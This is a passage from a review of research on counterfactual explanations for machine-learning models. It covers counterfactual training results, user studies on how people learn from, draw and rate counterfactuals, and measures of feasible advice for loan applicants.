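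Altmeyer and colleagues compared networks trained this way with ordinary ones on nine datasets. They generated the counterfactuals using ECCCo without its conformal penalty. They measured implausibility as the average distance to real examples of the target class, and with a statistic that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. The table covers six of the datasets. It lists validity, the share of searches that reached the desired class, first for the ordinary network and then after counterfactual training.

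| Dataset | Fall in implausibility, average distance | Fall in implausibility, whole sets | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles (synthetic) | 59% | 94% | 51%, 100% |
| California house prices | 11% | 63% | 100%, 100% |
| Credit-card defaults | 10% | 50% | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% | 25% | 100%, 94% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0%, not significant | 34% | 99%, 68% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | rose 70%, not significant | 100%, 100% |

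The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. On the census data, the average distance did not improve, while the measure that compares whole sets fell by a third. Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the many categorical features in these data prevented the search from finding enough valid counterfactuals during training. The plausibility figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so on the census data they leave out almost a third of the cases for the new network. Altmeyer and colleagues expected validity to fall, since the training removes easy and implausible ways to change the class, and they note that longer searches would find more counterfactuals. Accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changed except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially, and the networks became much harder to fool with adversarial examples.

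They also tried REVISE as the generator during training, but it usually improved plausibility less than ECCCo did and sometimes reduced it. This supports their view that a network learns most from counterfactuals that expose its own mistakes. REVISE's autoencoder masks some of those mistakes, which leaves less for training to correct.

The same training can make a network rely less on a feature that people cannot change, such as age, by leaving that feature out of the comparison in square brackets. On the credit-card data, the network's measured sensitivity to age dropped from 0.20 to zero, but counterfactuals that kept age fixed were 18% further from the query. On Give Me Some Credit, such counterfactuals were 66% closer, although sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71.

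### Teaching people how a system behaves

Someone who has to work with a system wants to predict what it will do. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether real training points help people learn to do this better than closest counterfactuals do. They expected training points to work better, because people who repeatedly see typical examples should form a better picture of the data.

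They invented a game in which each player runs a zoo and feeds a pack of aliens leaves from five plants. A good mixture makes the pack grow and a bad one makes it shrink. Growth depends on the amount of plant 2, but only if the mixture also contains one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. The other two plants have no effect. Players fed the aliens twelve times, and after every second round they saw what they could have fed the aliens instead for a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual for a decision tree that predicted growth. The other group saw only counterfactuals from the tree's training data.

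Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people online and analysed 74, after excluding those who had rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers. Both groups improved, but the group given the closest counterfactuals had larger packs towards the end. The difference changed over the rounds (interaction $p=0.017$) and was significant in the last two, but not when averaged over all rounds ($p=0.11$). Pack size is a noisy measure of learning, because each round multiplies the pack by a factor between 0 and 2. An early lucky choice affects the pack size in every later round, and a few excellent players can dominate a group's average.

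In the questionnaire, however, both groups rated the feedback about equally helpful, at 3.7 and 3.6 out of 5. When asked which plants mattered, the group with training points got 3.2 of 5 right on average and the other group got 2.9, where guessing would give 2.5. Only the group with training points scored significantly above chance, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Closest counterfactuals may have helped people play well without helping them explain why, but the evidence for this is weak.

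The experiment is also weaker evidence about the data manifold than its title suggests. Kuhl and colleagues trained the tree on a small random sample from a dataset of every possible combination of plants. The sample contained at most a third of the combinations, and the rest were missing by chance. A closest counterfactual outside the training data was therefore just as possible as one inside it. There was no equivalent of a customer who spends far less than anyone else with her income. The study does test the effect of distance. Players who saw training points had to compare mixtures that differed more from their own, and this seems to have slowed them down.

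Players also couldn't use what they already knew, because the game was about what aliens eat. A loan officer would notice that a low-income customer with no spending is odd, and might learn the wrong lesson from her or stop trusting the explanations. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar system, and point out that every change in the game was feasible and independent of the others. The result could easily be the opposite for experts, or for features that move together.

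Other experiments suggest that any effect of the type of counterfactual will be hard to detect, because even showing people counterfactuals at all has only a small effect. Kenny and colleagues cite a study by Greta Warren and colleagues in which people learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who had seen causal explanations and 59.0% for those who had seen no explanation.

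Kenny and colleagues would like to make such tests cheaper by using language models as stand-ins for people. They reran five studies with fourteen models to see whether the models ranked the explanations as people had. If $\mu_i$ is the average human result for explanation $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ the model's error for it, the model is sure to get the order of two explanations right when

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|.$$

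In the alcohol study, counterfactual and causal explanations differed by 2.2 points, so a language model that overrated causal explanations by three points more than counterfactual ones would reverse their order. Two kinds of counterfactual probably differ even less, and Kenny and colleagues make their argument only for explanations with clearly different structures. Language models are therefore unlikely to replace people soon for this question.

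### What people draw and how they rate

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to make counterfactuals instead of judging them. They showed 42 computer-science students 50 handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, each with the network's label and the correct one. The students edited each picture to help the network label it correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot, another five people did the same for 30 sketches of things like helicopters and pizzas.

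The students changed the digits far more than the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues did, and more than two methods that add a penalty for leaving the data. Only REVISE made changes of a similar size. Even students trying to make minimal edits changed more than the three methods that stay close to the query. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew in the rotor blades, while the programs made almost invisible changes to a few pixels. The network's average confidence in the correct class was also much higher for the human digits (94%) than for the programs' digits (between 33% and 66%), measured over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random.

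Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the class. Their other measures of fit to the data support this less strongly. REVISE scored clearly better than the students on the Local Outlier Factor. The students beat the best program on a test of how well the pictures could serve as training examples, by 50.1% to 49.3% for digits and by a wider margin for sketches. The human figures also come from averaging all the drawings for each image, and an average of 42 attempts at a five may look more typical than most of the individual ones.

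Treating these drawings as the standard for a good explanation raises another problem. The students knew what a five looks like but not what the network responds to, and the editing tool apparently gave them no feedback from it. They could draw a better five, but they had no way to find the smallest change that would make the network classify it correctly. Their pictures show what people think the right answer looks like. An auditor who wants to know why the network misclassified a legible five would learn more from seeing the few pixels that had to change to correct the result.

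Studies that ask people to rate finished counterfactuals are also divided. Delaney and colleagues describe work by Förster and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals from a new optimisation method more typical, realistic and suitable than those of Wachter and colleagues. Kuhl and colleagues found no difference in ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Overall, closeness to the training data had almost no correlation with the ratings (below 0.1 in size), and proximity and sparsity had almost none either. Only the trust score correlated with the ratings, at 0.31. It divides the distance to the nearest examples of any other class by the distance to the nearest examples of the counterfactual's own class,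 so it measures how clearly a point belongs to its class more than how near it is to the data.

All 85 counterfactuals came from a single generator, Van Looveren and Klaise's method, which is designed to keep them near typical examples. If none of them was very implausible, implausibility could hardly have affected the ratings. Opposite patterns also cancelled out in the overall figures. For mushrooms, distance from the data and the number and size of the changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings, while for obesity most measures correlated positively with the ratings. The direction of people's preferences is also uncertain. The researchers read the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, but the questionnaire coded "definitely yes" as 1 and "definitely no" as 4. Unless they reversed this scale before the analysis, the negative correlations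 mean that people preferred more and larger changes.

### Advice that people would follow

When a counterfactual is meant as advice, people seem to care most about whether they could follow it. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, analysed ratings of 30 counterfactuals by 206 people. The best predictors of satisfaction were how feasible people found the changes and how much they trusted the changes to bring about the outcome. Since each participant rated both satisfaction and these qualities, a good overall impression of a counterfactual may have raised all its ratings together. Rating patterns also differed between people with and without experience of machine learning or medicine, so results from the general public may not apply to doctors.

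How feasible a change is depends on the person. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed 20 people pairs of ways to get a refused loan application approved. One option in each pair was closer to the application, and the other was closer after weighting each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change. People chose the option that was closer without the weights in about 64% of cases. Their comments showed why the weights had failed. One participant, for example, would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

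Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice. From 25 choices in the first interview, they estimated weights for how hard each person found it to change each feature. In the second, people chose between an option that was closer by their own weights and one that was closer without weights. They chose the first 80% of the time. People also had limits on how much they could change. One said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Rounding the figures made no difference to people's choices.

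The researchers had generated the features of these applications independently, so common and rare combinations were not an issue here either. But the findings suggest that density is at best a rough substitute for feasibility. Density measures how many customers have a certain income and level of spending, whereas the applicant wants to know how hard it would be for her to reach them. A lender could ask her for her limits, as Choudhury and colleagues recommend, and then search for a plausible counterfactual within them.

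Feasible advice is still useless if the bank refuses her when she comes back. Kenny and colleagues combine the two concerns by measuring the value of advice as the average of

$$\text{Follows}\times\text{Benefit},$$

where the first factor is 1 if the person acts on the advice and 0 otherwise. This gives a way to weigh a nearby counterfactual against a more distant real one. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests on HELOC, for instance, 52% of the gradient search's counterfactuals survived changes to the model, against 83% of the nearest training examples. If staying valid is all that matters, the training example is better advice as long as people follow it at least 63% as often as the easier suggestion. Whether they would is an open question, since Choudhury's participants were choosing between options for imaginary loans and never had to earn the extra income.
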